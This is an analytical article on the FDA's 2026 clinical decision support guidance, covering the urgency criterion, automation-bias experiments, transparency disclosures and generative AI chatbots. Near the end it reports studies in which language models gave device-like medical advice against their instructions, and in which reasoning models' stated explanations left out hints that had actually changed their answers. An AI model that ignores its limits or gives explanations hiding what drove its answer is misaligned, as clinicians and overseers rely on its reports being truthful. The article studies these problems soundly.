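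The looser reading is harder to defend because doctors would not be shown real alternatives, such as a cheaper drug or one that is easier to take. A software company could also have a financial reason to leave them out. If three antibiotics were suitable, a company paid by one manufacturer could show only that manufacturer's drug, and the recommendation would still be clinically appropriate. The FDA could prevent this by stating plainly that a tool must show the alternatives whenever more than one option is appropriate.

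Even under the strict reading, a cautious company may add a second option that no doctor should choose, because only a program that offers a list of options can be exempt by law.

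## Urgent decisions and over-reliance on software

The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device no matter how many options it offers. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry won't have time to check the advice and is therefore likely to rely on it too much.

### From Criterion 3 to Criterion 4

In 2022 the FDA excluded urgent tools under two criteria. Software met Criterion 3 only if it was "not intended to support time-critical decision-making", according to *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), which despite its title is a transcript of the 2022 text by the consulting firm Innolitics. The FDA also said tools for "critical, time-sensitive" decisions failed Criterion 4, because a clinician probably wouldn't have time to review the basis of the recommendation.

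On January 6, 2026, the FDA removed the urgency condition from its list for Criterion 3 and moved its explanation of why urgency matters to Criterion 4. The sentence that excludes urgent tools under Criterion 4 did not change, although Covington describes urgency as a new element of that criterion.

Two days after the FDA made this edit, Gonzalez and Newberger pointed out that it had removed "all but one" of the references to urgency under Criterion 3. Lawyers at Polsinelli, writing in the National Law Review, also noticed the remaining reference and thought it might be an oversight.

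The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 to make what it called a "minor correction" on pages 13 and 14. It deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the changes it had made on January 6. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current text, includes the history note about this correction.

The note doesn't quote the deleted words, but the 2022 text suggests what they were. In that version, a list of options met Criterion 3 as long as the software wasn't meant for urgent decisions. A cross-reference under Criterion 4 repeated that tools for urgent decisions failed Criterion 3. Both passages are still in the 2026 guidance, without the mention of urgency.

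The FDA's device examples don't fully reflect the move to Criterion 4. Eleven of the 32 examples involve urgent decisions, and in 2022 the agency said that all eleven failed Criterion 3, without mentioning Criterion 4. It now says that ten of them fail "Criterion 3 or 4", usually because the tool gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted this partial mismatch in its summary, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.

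The most sensible reading is that the software fails Criterion 3 because its output is specific and Criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. The eleventh example supports this reading, since the FDA gives a separate reason for each criterion. A program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes fails Criterion 3 because its users are patients and Criterion 4 because the decision is urgent.

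### Why the move matters a little

A tool has to meet all four criteria to be exempt, so an urgent tool that fails one is no more exempt than an urgent tool that fails two. Gonzalez and Newberger conclude that the change has no practical effect, and no urgent tool in the FDA's examples became exempt.

Moving the exclusion for urgent decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 gives it a stronger legal basis. The word "recommendations" in Criterion 3 implies nothing about how quickly someone must act, and doctors often make recommendations to each other in emergencies. Criterion 4 requires software to enable a clinician "to independently review" the basis for its advice, and that review takes time.

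Critics can still argue that the Act doesn't require exempt software to leave clinicians enough time to review the basis of its advice. Criterion 4 is about what the maker intends the software to enable, and the Act doesn't mention urgency. Whether the clinician has a reasonable opportunity for that review is also a factor in the procedure for bringing exempt software back under regulation. There would be less need for this factor if every exempt tool already had to leave enough time.

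The FDA could reply that the question is meant for tools that clinicians end up using under more pressure than the maker expected. That seems plausible, because a company that sells a tool for decisions doctors must make within seconds can hardly claim that it intends them to read the underlying studies first.

Urgency also affects the regulation of more tools than it did in 2022. A stroke program that recommended only one treatment was a device then, whether or not the decision was urgent. Under the new policy on single recommendations, urgency may be the only reason the FDA would still regulate such a program.

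### Two errors in the commentary

Hardian Health says that many people wrongly concluded that urgent tools were now exempt after seeing that the condition had disappeared from the list for Criterion 3. Coverage of the change could easily give that impression. *Stranger Things* (2026), an article by Epstein Becker Green lawyers in National Law Review, lists the removal as one of the most notable changes and doesn't mention that Criterion 4 still excludes urgent tools. It adds that the FDA had denied the CDS Coalition's petition in January 2025 and defended its 2022 position, which makes the edit look like more of a retreat than it was.

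The FDA still warns that clinicians may follow incorrect advice from software or fail to act because it didn't prompt them, and that this automation bias increases when they must act urgently. Sheppard Mullin wrote that the agency had removed its discussion of automation bias and urgency, and that this expanded what software could do without becoming a device. The FDA did remove the discussion from Criterion 3, but it moved most of it to Criterion 4.

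The FDA deleted one claim from its 2022 guidance, that automation bias "may be more likely" when software gives one answer instead of a list of options or complete information. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*, noticed this but described it as a change to the definition of automation bias, which is the same in both versions.

The FDA still says that it considers "the level of software automation" under Criterion 4, but it has removed the 2022 passage on single answers that explained why that level mattered, and hasn't replaced it. The current wording would allow a future FDA to argue that a tool with only one answer is too automated to meet Criterion 4, which would also take the tool outside the enforcement policy. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the agency's own examples of single-answer tools.

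### Testing the boundary

Four of the eleven urgent examples also fail Criterion 1 because they analyze signals or patterns, and a fifth, the insulin calculator, is for patients. The other six use acceptable data and are for clinicians, so they best show what the FDA means by urgent.

| Tool | What it tells the clinician | Why the decision may be urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis or stroke alert | The patient may have a life-threatening condition | Delay can cause death or brain damage |
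| Heart attack detection, from ECG reports and blood tests | The patient's heart may not be getting enough blood | Heart muscle may be dying |
| Stroke drug selection, from a radiologist's score | Whether to start a specific drug | Some stroke drugs only help if given within hours |
| Stroke transfer | Whether to send the patient to a major stroke center | The same, plus travel time |
| Digoxin toxicity | Whether the patient probably has too much of this heart drug and needs an antidote | Severe poisoning can stop the heart |
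| Heart failure | Whether the patient is likely to need hospital care | The FDA doesn't say |

The first five are easy to accept as urgent. In May 2026 Bayesian Health, which had welcomed the 2022 guidance, announced that its sepsis tool had received 510(k) clearance (*Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, Health IT Outcomes). Makers of sepsis alerts are evidently still going through device review, although a tool that monitors patients continuously might also fail Criterion 1.

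Like the digoxin program, an exempt program uses laboratory results from the patient's record to help prevent harm from digoxin. When a doctor prescribes the drug, the exempt program flags low potassium or magnesium, which make it more dangerous. The doctor can usually wait at that point, whereas the digoxin program is for patients who may already be poisoned.

The heart failure program is the hardest example to explain because the FDA gives no time frame for its prediction. The decision is clearly urgent if the program predicts that a patient will need hospital care tonight, but if it predicts a hospital stay within the next month, the clinician could spend an afternoon checking the prediction before changing the patient's medication. A company whose program predicts hospital stays within 30 days can't tell whether the example applies to it.

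The FDA gives a specific time frame for urgency only once, when it rules out a cardiovascular risk tool that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A patient at high risk of a heart attack within a day may need to go to hospital immediately, while a high ten-year risk usually means discussing a statin at an appointment.

In the FDA's example, 24 hours is the period the prediction covers, not the time the doctor has to respond, so the example doesn't set a 24-hour rule. Cooley comes close to implying such a rule when it describes device software as giving recommendations that need an immediate response, "e.g., within 24 hours".

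The shortest prediction period that the FDA has clearly accepted is 90 days, in its lung transplant example. The status of periods between one day and 90 days is uncertain. Covington notes that developers were already asking in 2022 when a decision counts as time-critical, and that the FDA still hasn't answered.

The clinical setting alone doesn't determine whether software is exempt either. The FDA says that software offering standard sets of orders for patients entering critical care can be exempt, even though these patients are very ill and doctors may need to act quickly.

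Developers could also be misled by what the FDA's examples leave out. One example is a program that analyzes brain images to tell whether a stroke comes from a blocked vessel or from bleeding. Doctors need to know this quickly, because a drug that dissolves clots can be fatal if the brain is bleeding. Yet the FDA says only that the program fails Criteria 1, 2 and 3, and it tells readers to assume that a tool meets any criterion its example doesn't mention. By that rule, this program would meet Criterion 4.

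The FDA probably didn't mention urgency because the program already failed three other criteria. It surely didn't mean that this decision leaves plenty of time for review. This also makes its silence about urgency in other examples less informative.

### How long does checking take?

The FDA describes the role of urgency in two ways. In one passage, it says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet Criterion 4, which sounds like a flat rule. In another, it "considers" urgency when deciding whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. The second version is better because the time available matters only in comparison with the time a clinician needs for that review.

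Some advice takes little time to check. If a doctor in an emergency department orders penicillin and the software warns of a recorded penicillin allergy, the doctor can confirm the allergy in a few seconds. The FDA includes allergy warnings in its examples of exempt software and makes no exception for emergencies.

A stroke transfer tool could be almost as simple if it applied a published rule with three conditions and showed that the patient met all of them. A stroke doctor who knew the rule might check this in under a minute, before the ambulance arrived. The flat rule treats this tool as a device, just like one that reaches the same answer by combining 200 facts from the patient's record and would be impossible to check in that time.

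A test that compared the time available for a decision with the time needed to review the software's reasoning would fit the Act better and reward developers for making urgent tools easy to check. It would also be harder to apply, because companies would have to show how long clinicians take to review the reasoning, perhaps through the usability testing that the FDA already suggests for some tools. A flat rule would be cheaper to follow and more predictable if people knew which decisions were urgent, but the FDA hasn't specified them.

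Excluding at least the tools that nobody can check in time makes sense. Congress exempted decision support on the understanding that a clinician could catch its mistakes. When the clinician can't, the FDA has good reason to test the software beforehand. This holds even if urgency has no effect on automation bias, because a doctor with no time to check the software has to trust it or ignore it.

Cooley objects that doctors make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their work. This is a fair criticism of the exclusion, which is vague and could cover much of hospital medicine. It is a less convincing argument for exempting urgent tools, because doctors who can make decisions quickly can't necessarily find software errors quickly.

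### The paper the FDA cites

The FDA still says that urgency increases automation bias, and in 2022 it also said that a single answer was more likely than a list to mislead clinicians. The only evidence it cites for these claims is the 2004 conference paper that Evans criticized.

That paper is Cummings (2004), *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, which discusses decision aids mainly in aviation and military command. Cummings argues that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. The paper is relevant to the claim about urgency, but it is not an experiment on clinicians.

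Cooley complains that the paper is older than the widespread use of smartphones. Its age is not a serious problem by itself, because people's tendency to trust machines may not have changed much. The bigger problem is that pilots and doctors, though both work under pressure, have different training and different ways to check a computer's output.

The FDA also changed what it cites the paper to support. In 2022 the footnote followed the claim that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, but in 2026 it follows the term "automation bias" at the start of the discussion. Neither version has a footnote on the sentence about urgency, though the paper's title fits that claim best.

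### Experiments with wrong advice

More recent experiments show that wrong advice from software can mislead clinicians. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got the original advice. The researchers put errors into the other group's advice for three cases.

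The doctors who got the original advice scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the flawed advice scored about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 21 points.

This is a large effect for doctors who had learned to be critical of AI, but automation bias may not explain all of it. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so some of the difference may come from the other group losing that help on three cases, rather than from being misled. A third group with no AI advice would have separated the two effects. The study was also small and used written cases, so the doctors couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague.

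An earlier and larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), did measure how clinicians performed without AI. It tested 457 US hospital clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

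Some clinicians also saw explanations highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the biased model's predictions, but their accuracy still fell by about 9 percentage points. Policies that rely on clinicians to review software's reasoning may therefore fail to prevent such errors. However, a highlighted X-ray gives a doctor much less information than a cited guideline and a list of the facts that matched it, and software that analyzes X-rays doesn't qualify for the exemption.

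### Does urgency make it worse?

Unlike those two experiments, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) varied how much time the clinicians had. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice, and worked under time pressure for part of the experiment.

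The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but the researchers found an automation bias rate of 7%, meaning that an expert abandoned a correct initial estimate after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the wrong advice and their estimates suffer more.

This partly supports the FDA's claim, made without qualification, that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The experiment suggests that urgency may make the bias more severe but not more frequent. With only 28 participants, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest increase in frequency. Estimating cell percentages under time pressure is also very different from treating a patient who may be dying, and we don't know which way that difference would change the result.

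### Is one answer worse than several?

None of these experiments compared clinicians given a single wrong answer with clinicians given a list that included it. The FDA would have needed such a comparison to support its 2022 claim, but it didn't cite one.

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) compared different ways of showing an AI's output to doctors. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 77% when they saw the probability of each of seven possible diagnoses, but it didn't improve when they saw only the probability that the spot was malignant.

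That result supports showing more than one possibility, but the comparison isn't a fair test of the FDA's claim, because the doctors had to choose among seven diagnoses and a single probability of malignancy doesn't identify any of them. A better test would have compared the full set of probabilities with the name of the most likely diagnosis, in cases where the AI was wrong.

The result of that test is not obvious, because showing doctors a list can cause mistakes as well as prevent them. If a program's first choice is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the right answer is further down its list in 60 of the other 100, showing the list could prevent at most 60 wrong diagnoses. If the list also led doctors to abandon a correct first choice in 7% of the 900 cases, it would cause 63 new mistakes and do more harm than good, even before counting the time doctors spent reading it.

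## What a clinician must be able to review

A doctor can't check a recommendation without knowing where it came from. Congress didn't specify what software must show clinicians to meet Criterion 4, so the FDA recommends a set of disclosures.

### The four disclosures

The FDA recommends that the maker tell clinicians:

1. what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
2. which medical information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good the data must be
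3. how the developer built and validated the algorithm, in plain language
4. which facts about the individual patient bear on the recommendation, and whether any data are missing, corrupted or unexpected

The maker summarizes the algorithm's approach, such as an expert panel or a statistical model. It describes the data so that clinicians can judge whether their patients resemble the people in it and whether the maker followed good practice, such as testing the algorithm on separate data. It also reports the results of validation studies and identifies any patient groups for whom the algorithm is untested or performs unevenly.

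The maker can put the first three disclosures in the software or in its labeling, which can include a manual. The facts about the patient belong in the software's output because they change with every case. A doctor could therefore use an exempt tool every day without opening the document that describes its validation.

These disclosures are optional. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their own approach works, but it doesn't specify which developers need it or what result would be good enough.

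### What changed in 2026

In 2022 the FDA recommended "a summary of the logic or methods" behind the software's recommendations, according to Innolitics' transcript of that guidance. The FDA now recommends a summary of "the general approach", with detail suited to the user and the setting. This summary "could include" the logic or methods.

The FDA also shortened a related sentence. In 2022 it wanted background information on the inputs, the algorithm's logic or methods, the datasets and the validation, but now it mentions only "underlying sources".

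The advice on information overload is new. The FDA wants makers to start with the information that matters most to the decision and to make further detail available as appropriate. For example, a treatment tool might show on its main screen which guideline conditions the patient meets and link to the full validation report.

The current text appears to contain an editing error. The 2022 text said that "relevant sources" should be identified and available to the user. The current text instead says that "the software output or labeling" should be, but it still gives practice guidelines and published literature as examples, so the FDA presumably still means sources.

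### Is the burden lighter or heavier?

Law firms disagree about what these edits mean for developers. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA now expects less detail, and welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. Jones Day (2026) also lists "softened" transparency requirements among the changes. Covington sees the same recommendations as in 2022, with much more emphasis on making the information usable.

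Two other firms think the FDA has become more demanding. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) finds a greater emphasis on transparency about data, logic and how software generates its recommendations. Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance* (2026) describes "strengthened expectations" and concludes that it will be harder for "black box" models, whose workings users can't see, to qualify.

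The FDA already recommended in 2022 that developers explain their software's logic in plain language, identify its inputs and disclose its validation and limitations. Snell & Wilmer says developers are "now expected" to do this, but the text of the 2026 guidance doesn't support the view that the FDA is asking for more. Faegre Drinker is right that black-box software is more likely to count as a device, but that was also true under the earlier guidance.

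The January 2026 guidance relaxes the earlier recommendations mainly on the general description of the algorithm. The recommendations on inputs, validation studies and patient-specific facts are the same as before, and the one on datasets is almost the same. The FDA still says that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, so a developer who leaves the logic out of the manual may have to explain much of it on the screen.

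An added phrase calls for a description of the algorithm that gives the intended clinician enough detail to see what the advice is based on. This could work against developers, because it sets a minimum for what they must disclose as well as a limit, which is how Jones Day reads it. A company that wrote only "this tool uses machine learning" would struggle to show that a family doctor could understand the basis of the tool's advice.

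### How much can a company keep secret?

The FDA does mention proprietary algorithms, despite Covington's complaint, but it says only that a maker should provide adequate background information "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". It doesn't say how much the maker can withhold.

The FDA wants clinicians to know which inputs the software uses and, in one of its examples, which of them most influenced the result. The FDA's list does not call for source code or the exact weight that a formula gives to each input.

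Suppose a company sells a formula that estimates how quickly a patient's kidneys will fail. It could probably keep the formula's coefficients secret if it disclosed the inputs, described the patients it studied and showed that a high potassium level had raised this patient's estimate. A doctor could then question whether the potassium result was reliable, but couldn't redo the calculation.

### A kidney tool that passes and a mammogram tool that fails

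The FDA's examples are a better guide than its general wording to how much detail it wants, and its Criterion 4 examples barely changed in 2026. Two of them fail only this criterion. The table compares those two with the program for end-stage renal disease, which passes.

| Disclosure | Kidney treatment options | Follow-up after a mammogram | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, user and patients | Given | Given | Given |
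| Inputs | Identified, with quality requirements | Not adequately disclosed | Identified |
| Development and validation | Plain-language description and named guidelines | Size of the dataset and summary results only | Full study reports not available |
| Patient-specific facts | How the patient matches the guidelines, and any missing data | Key variables not shown | Closest studies and drug warnings not shown |
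| Result | Can be exempt | Device | Device |

The mammogram program reads a patient's medical record, including the radiologist's report, and lists follow-up options for the clinician to consider. It doesn't analyze the mammogram itself, and the decision isn't urgent. The developers trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and measured its performance by how many cancers doctors later found with extra imaging and biopsies.

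That sounds like a lot of evidence, but the FDA finds three gaps in what the clinician learns:

- The clinician can't tell which facts the program takes from the record or the radiologist's report.
- The company doesn't give details about the independence of the datasets it used to develop and validate the algorithm, or about how the cases vary by site, breast density and ethnicity.
- The program doesn't show which variables most influenced its recommendations.

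The dataset's size doesn't make up for missing details about its contents. If 90,000 of the 100,000 cases came from one hospital, a doctor could learn little from the other nine sites about how the program performs elsewhere. If the developers tested the program on cases they had also used to train it, the results would probably look better than they should. Dense tissue can hide a tumor on a mammogram, so a program that works well for most women might do worse for women with dense breasts.

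The kidney program is easier to explain because its logic comes from published guidelines, which describe the studies behind their advice. The mammogram algorithm learned its rules from data, so a clinician has no equivalent document to read.

However, the FDA doesn't rule out trained models. All three of its objections concern what the company tells the clinician, and the company could answer them without changing the algorithm. The FDA also sets no minimum accuracy under Criterion 4, so software with mediocre results might qualify for the exemption if the company disclosed them. Without an explanation of the algorithm, the software would not qualify, even if the algorithm were excellent.

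### Two lists based on clinical studies

The depression program uses the patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies, then ranks FDA-authorized treatments by the outcomes those studies reported. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software does almost the same thing for chemotherapy drugs.

The chemotherapy program shows the oncologist how its makers selected the studies and identifies the full reports. It summarizes the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether the researchers assigned treatments at random. It also shows which studies best match the patient and includes warnings from the drugs' labels. The depression program doesn't make the full reports available, identify the closest studies or show the warnings.

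This comparison is useful to developers because the two programs work so similarly. But the FDA says the depression program fails because of its gaps "taken together", so it isn't clear whether one gap alone would make a program fail. It's also unclear whether linking to a paywalled article counts as making the report available.

The chemotherapy example also fits awkwardly with the new advice on information overload. If a recommendation relied on 12 studies of 15 pages each, the oncologist would have 180 pages to read. Most oncologists would probably use the short summaries and turn to the full reports when something looks wrong.

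### Can validation results help a doctor check one answer?

Validation results describe how software performs across many patients. If a program was right for 900 of 1,000 patients in a study, a doctor can't tell from that figure whether its advice for a new patient is wrong. Better results make it more reasonable to trust the program without checking, which is close to the reliance that Criterion 4 is supposed to prevent.

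Validation details help a doctor notice when a patient is unlike the people in the study. If the developers tested a program only on adults under 70, its advice about an 85-year-old deserves more suspicion. Clinicians seem to want this information. In the interview study *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they asked about the population behind a model, its performance in clinically meaningful terms, and its limits. They also wanted the information in an accessible format, which supports the FDA's advice on information overload.

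Clinicians may not be able to judge whether a developer followed good practice. *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* reports a survey of 19 clinicians, about 80% of whom said they didn't know how to analyze a model's errors. The survey was small, and doing such an analysis is harder than reading about one. Still, the FDA relies on clinicians to spot weaknesses in a validation study, which is difficult even for people who do it professionally.

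Telling doctors about a system's validation could also make them less careful. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an experiment on physicians who received misleading AI suggestions, the researchers didn't tell the physicians whether the system had been validated. They think the physicians probably assumed it had been, and that this may have led them to follow its suggestions.

Facts about the patient are more useful for checking a single answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) followed a team developing software that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. The developers were surprised that clinicians didn't ask for detailed explanations of the algorithm. Instead, the clinicians compared their own assessment with a graph that broke the prediction into five-second windows. For one infant, the software predicted a 76% risk, but the clinicians concluded that the risk was low.

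This suggests that the last of the FDA's four disclosures helps most in catching individual errors. The clinicians could disagree with the software because they had examined the infant themselves, not because they understood how it worked.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

In the trial of 457 hospital clinicians, highlighted X-rays did little to protect them from a biased model. Newer experiments have tested written reasons and cited sources, which are closer to what the FDA wants exempt software to show.

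In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to choose drugs for patients in 15 written cases. All the students got advice from an AI model that was right about 73% of the time, but only some also saw the model's explanations. The explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong.

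Explanations still helped on balance. In 1,000 decisions, they would add about 46 correct answers in the 730 cases where the AI was right and lose about 13 in the 270 where it was wrong. If both effects stayed the same size per case, explanations would improve overall results with any tool that was right more than about 44% of the time.

But Criterion 4 is supposed to help clinicians catch mistakes, and the explanations in this experiment made that harder. The AI's reasoning was just as persuasive when its answer was wrong. Explaining wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw the AI's two best options with a probability for each, compared with 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. Experienced doctors might do better than students, although the most capable students lost more accuracy than average when they were also unsure.

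*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI answers with cited sources on 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered each written question, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

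The sources helped the physicians reject the AI's bad advice when the sources didn't seem to support it. Physicians who were right at first kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where the AI was wrong and none of its sources seemed to support its answer. When at least one source did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases.

The experiment can't show that the citations caused the mistakes, because these numbers are small and nobody saw the AI's answers without sources. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Trusting supported answers was also usually sensible, since the AI was right on about 93% of questions when most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting source, compared with 66% when they didn't.

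The best recent evidence for explanations comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They gave 153 primary care doctors AI suggestions about skin conditions, with several kinds of explanation. Experienced doctors who saw written explanations benefited whether or not the AI was right.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the task was so hard that the doctors' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI. They had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. The doctors also improved most with the basic version, which showed the AI's prediction and confidence but no explanation.

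Other studies are mixed too:

- Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations made 111 medical students less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement.
- *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations improved clinicians' overall record of accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.
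- *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which experts who saw highlighted images were more likely to overrule wrong predictions.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to software's advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. None of these experiments tested the FDA's four disclosures together, and a warning about missing data might work better than a persuasive paragraph. But the evidence is too weak to assume that a clinician who can review the software's reasons will usually notice when those reasons are wrong.

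### Intent and understanding

A software company could argue that this research doesn't affect its legal position, because Criterion 4 concerns the maker's intent and the Act doesn't require proof that clinicians understand the explanation or catch mistakes.

This is the right reading of the Act. The FDA summarizes the criterion slightly differently, saying the software must be intended to enable review so that clinicians "do not rely primarily on such recommendations, but rather on their own judgment". That wording leaves out the Act's second mention of intent and makes clinicians' actual behavior sound like part of the test. A company in a dispute with the agency would have good reason to quote the statute instead.

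However, the FDA can infer a company's intent from a product's design as well as from what the company says. If a usability test shows that most doctors can't say what a program's recommendation is based on, and the company sells the program unchanged, it would have trouble claiming that it intended to let them review the basis. This gives a cautious company a reason not to run the test. The FDA could reduce the problem by saying which kinds of software need a usability test.

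It could also say that the test should measure whether the disclosures help doctors catch the software's errors. A test of this kind would include some cases in which the software is wrong, and compare doctors who see the disclosures with doctors who don't. If both groups followed the wrong advice equally often, the disclosures would not be helping. Asking doctors whether they can find and understand an explanation would miss the failure in the dermatology experiment, where physicians read the sources and still gave up correct answers.

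Developers could also have doctors enter their own opinion before the program shows its recommendation and reasons. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people did worse with wrong AI suggestions if they saw them before making their own diagnosis. The FDA doesn't suggest this step, but it allows other approaches, and the step would take little time when a decision isn't urgent.

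## Generative AI and tools for patients

Most of the FDA's examples describe software that does one job, such as listing treatments for kidney failure. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond to almost any question, so its developers have a harder time finding an example that matches their product.

A National Law Review article linked the January changes to the administration's support for generative AI. But the FDA wrote no separate rules for AI, so a program built on a language model must meet the same four criteria as a drug interaction checker.

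At the March town hall, someone asked how Criterion 4 applies to language models. FDA staff replied that software using a language model "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations, but they didn't say what would be sufficient.

*Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites American Medical Association figures showing that the share of physicians who use AI in practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026. These figures include documentation and scheduling tools, so the share who use AI for medical advice is probably lower. Yet MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Any generative AI product that gives a doctor advice about a patient is therefore exempt, covered by enforcement discretion, not intended for medical use, or on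 the market without the review it needs.

### A chatbot for clinicians

A hospital might add a chatbot to its patient record system so that doctors can ask about their patients. The legal problem depends on what a doctor asks:

| Request | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Possible causes of a cough | Several diagnoses | None under Criterion 3 |
| An antibiotic for a bladder infection | One drug | Fails Criterion 3, but the FDA won't enforce if no other drug is appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria |
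| The meaning of an attached ECG tracing | An interpretation | Fails Criterion 1 |
| Treatment for a patient who is having a seizure | A drug and dose | Fails Criterion 4 |

The FDA classifies software by function, but a chatbot has no fixed list of functions. If "answering clinical questions" is a single function, one kind of request could make the whole chatbot a device. The FDA's example of a differential diagnosis tool suggests this, since the tool fails Criterion 3 even though it often gives a list of possible diagnoses.

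A developer could narrow the chatbot's purpose by having it block attachments, decline urgent questions and always list the reasonable options. These limits would be better evidence of intent than a disclaimer, but language models don't always follow their instructions. If doctors asked 10,000 questions a day and the chatbot broke its limits 1% of the time, it would give 100 answers a day that the developer had meant to prevent. Occasional failures shouldn't change what the developer intends, but a developer that knew about the 100 answers and did nothing would find it harder to argue that it didn't intend them.

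*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two popular models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, would give the kind of advice that makes software a medical device. Both readily did so across a range of scenarios. They did so despite instructions to comply with the FDA's guidance, according to an earlier version of the study, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024). The models gave such advice most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*.

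Both models are well out of date, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The study also predates the 2026 guidance, so the FDA might no longer object to some of the single answers that would have counted against a tool then. The emergency results are still relevant because tools for urgent decisions still fail Criterion 4.

Under Criterion 2, the FDA expects general medical information to be "independently verified and validated as accurate" and reliable. A chatbot can answer from documents it looks up or from what it learned in training, and its training text usually includes a great deal that nobody has checked. A chatbot that answers only from current guidelines would be more likely to meet this expectation than one that relies on its training.

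It isn't clear that training data counts as an input. The FDA's mammogram program learned from 100,000 cases, and the agency objected under Criterion 4 to how little the company disclosed about them, but had no objection under Criterion 2. If the FDA treats language models the same way, a developer's main problem is explaining the training data, which may be impossible if another company built the model and keeps that data secret.

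### Do a model's reasons show how it reached its answer?

A doctor can ask a chatbot why it recommends a drug, and it will usually give a fluent explanation with references. But the explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe what produced the recommendation.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that write out their reasoning before answering mentioned the hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had affected the answer. Both models are now old, and the experiment didn't involve doctors or patients, but it shows that a model can give plausible reasons for an answer while leaving out an important one.

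How much this matters legally depends on what "basis" means in Criterion 4. It could mean whatever caused the software to give its advice. Some of the FDA's wording suggests this. The agency wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and it criticized the mammogram program for not showing which variables influenced the result. If "basis" does mean this, few language models could qualify, because even their developers can't fully trace why a model gave a particular answer.

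"Basis" could also mean the evidence that supports the advice. A doctor who opens the cited guideline and sees that the patient meets its conditions can reach an independent conclusion, regardless of how the model produced the advice. This reading fits the purpose of Criterion 4 better, because the doctor relies on the guideline rather than the software.

A doctor who checks only a model's citations can miss what the model left out. For example, it might cite a real guideline that supports drug A but omit a newer one that prefers drug B. In a dermatology experiment where the AI cited sources, physicians often gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

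Developers can narrow the gap by having the software search a fixed set of guidelines first, show the doctor the passages it found, and limit the model to those passages and the patient's record. The model could still misread a passage or rely on its training, but the doctor would see most of what it was supposed to use.

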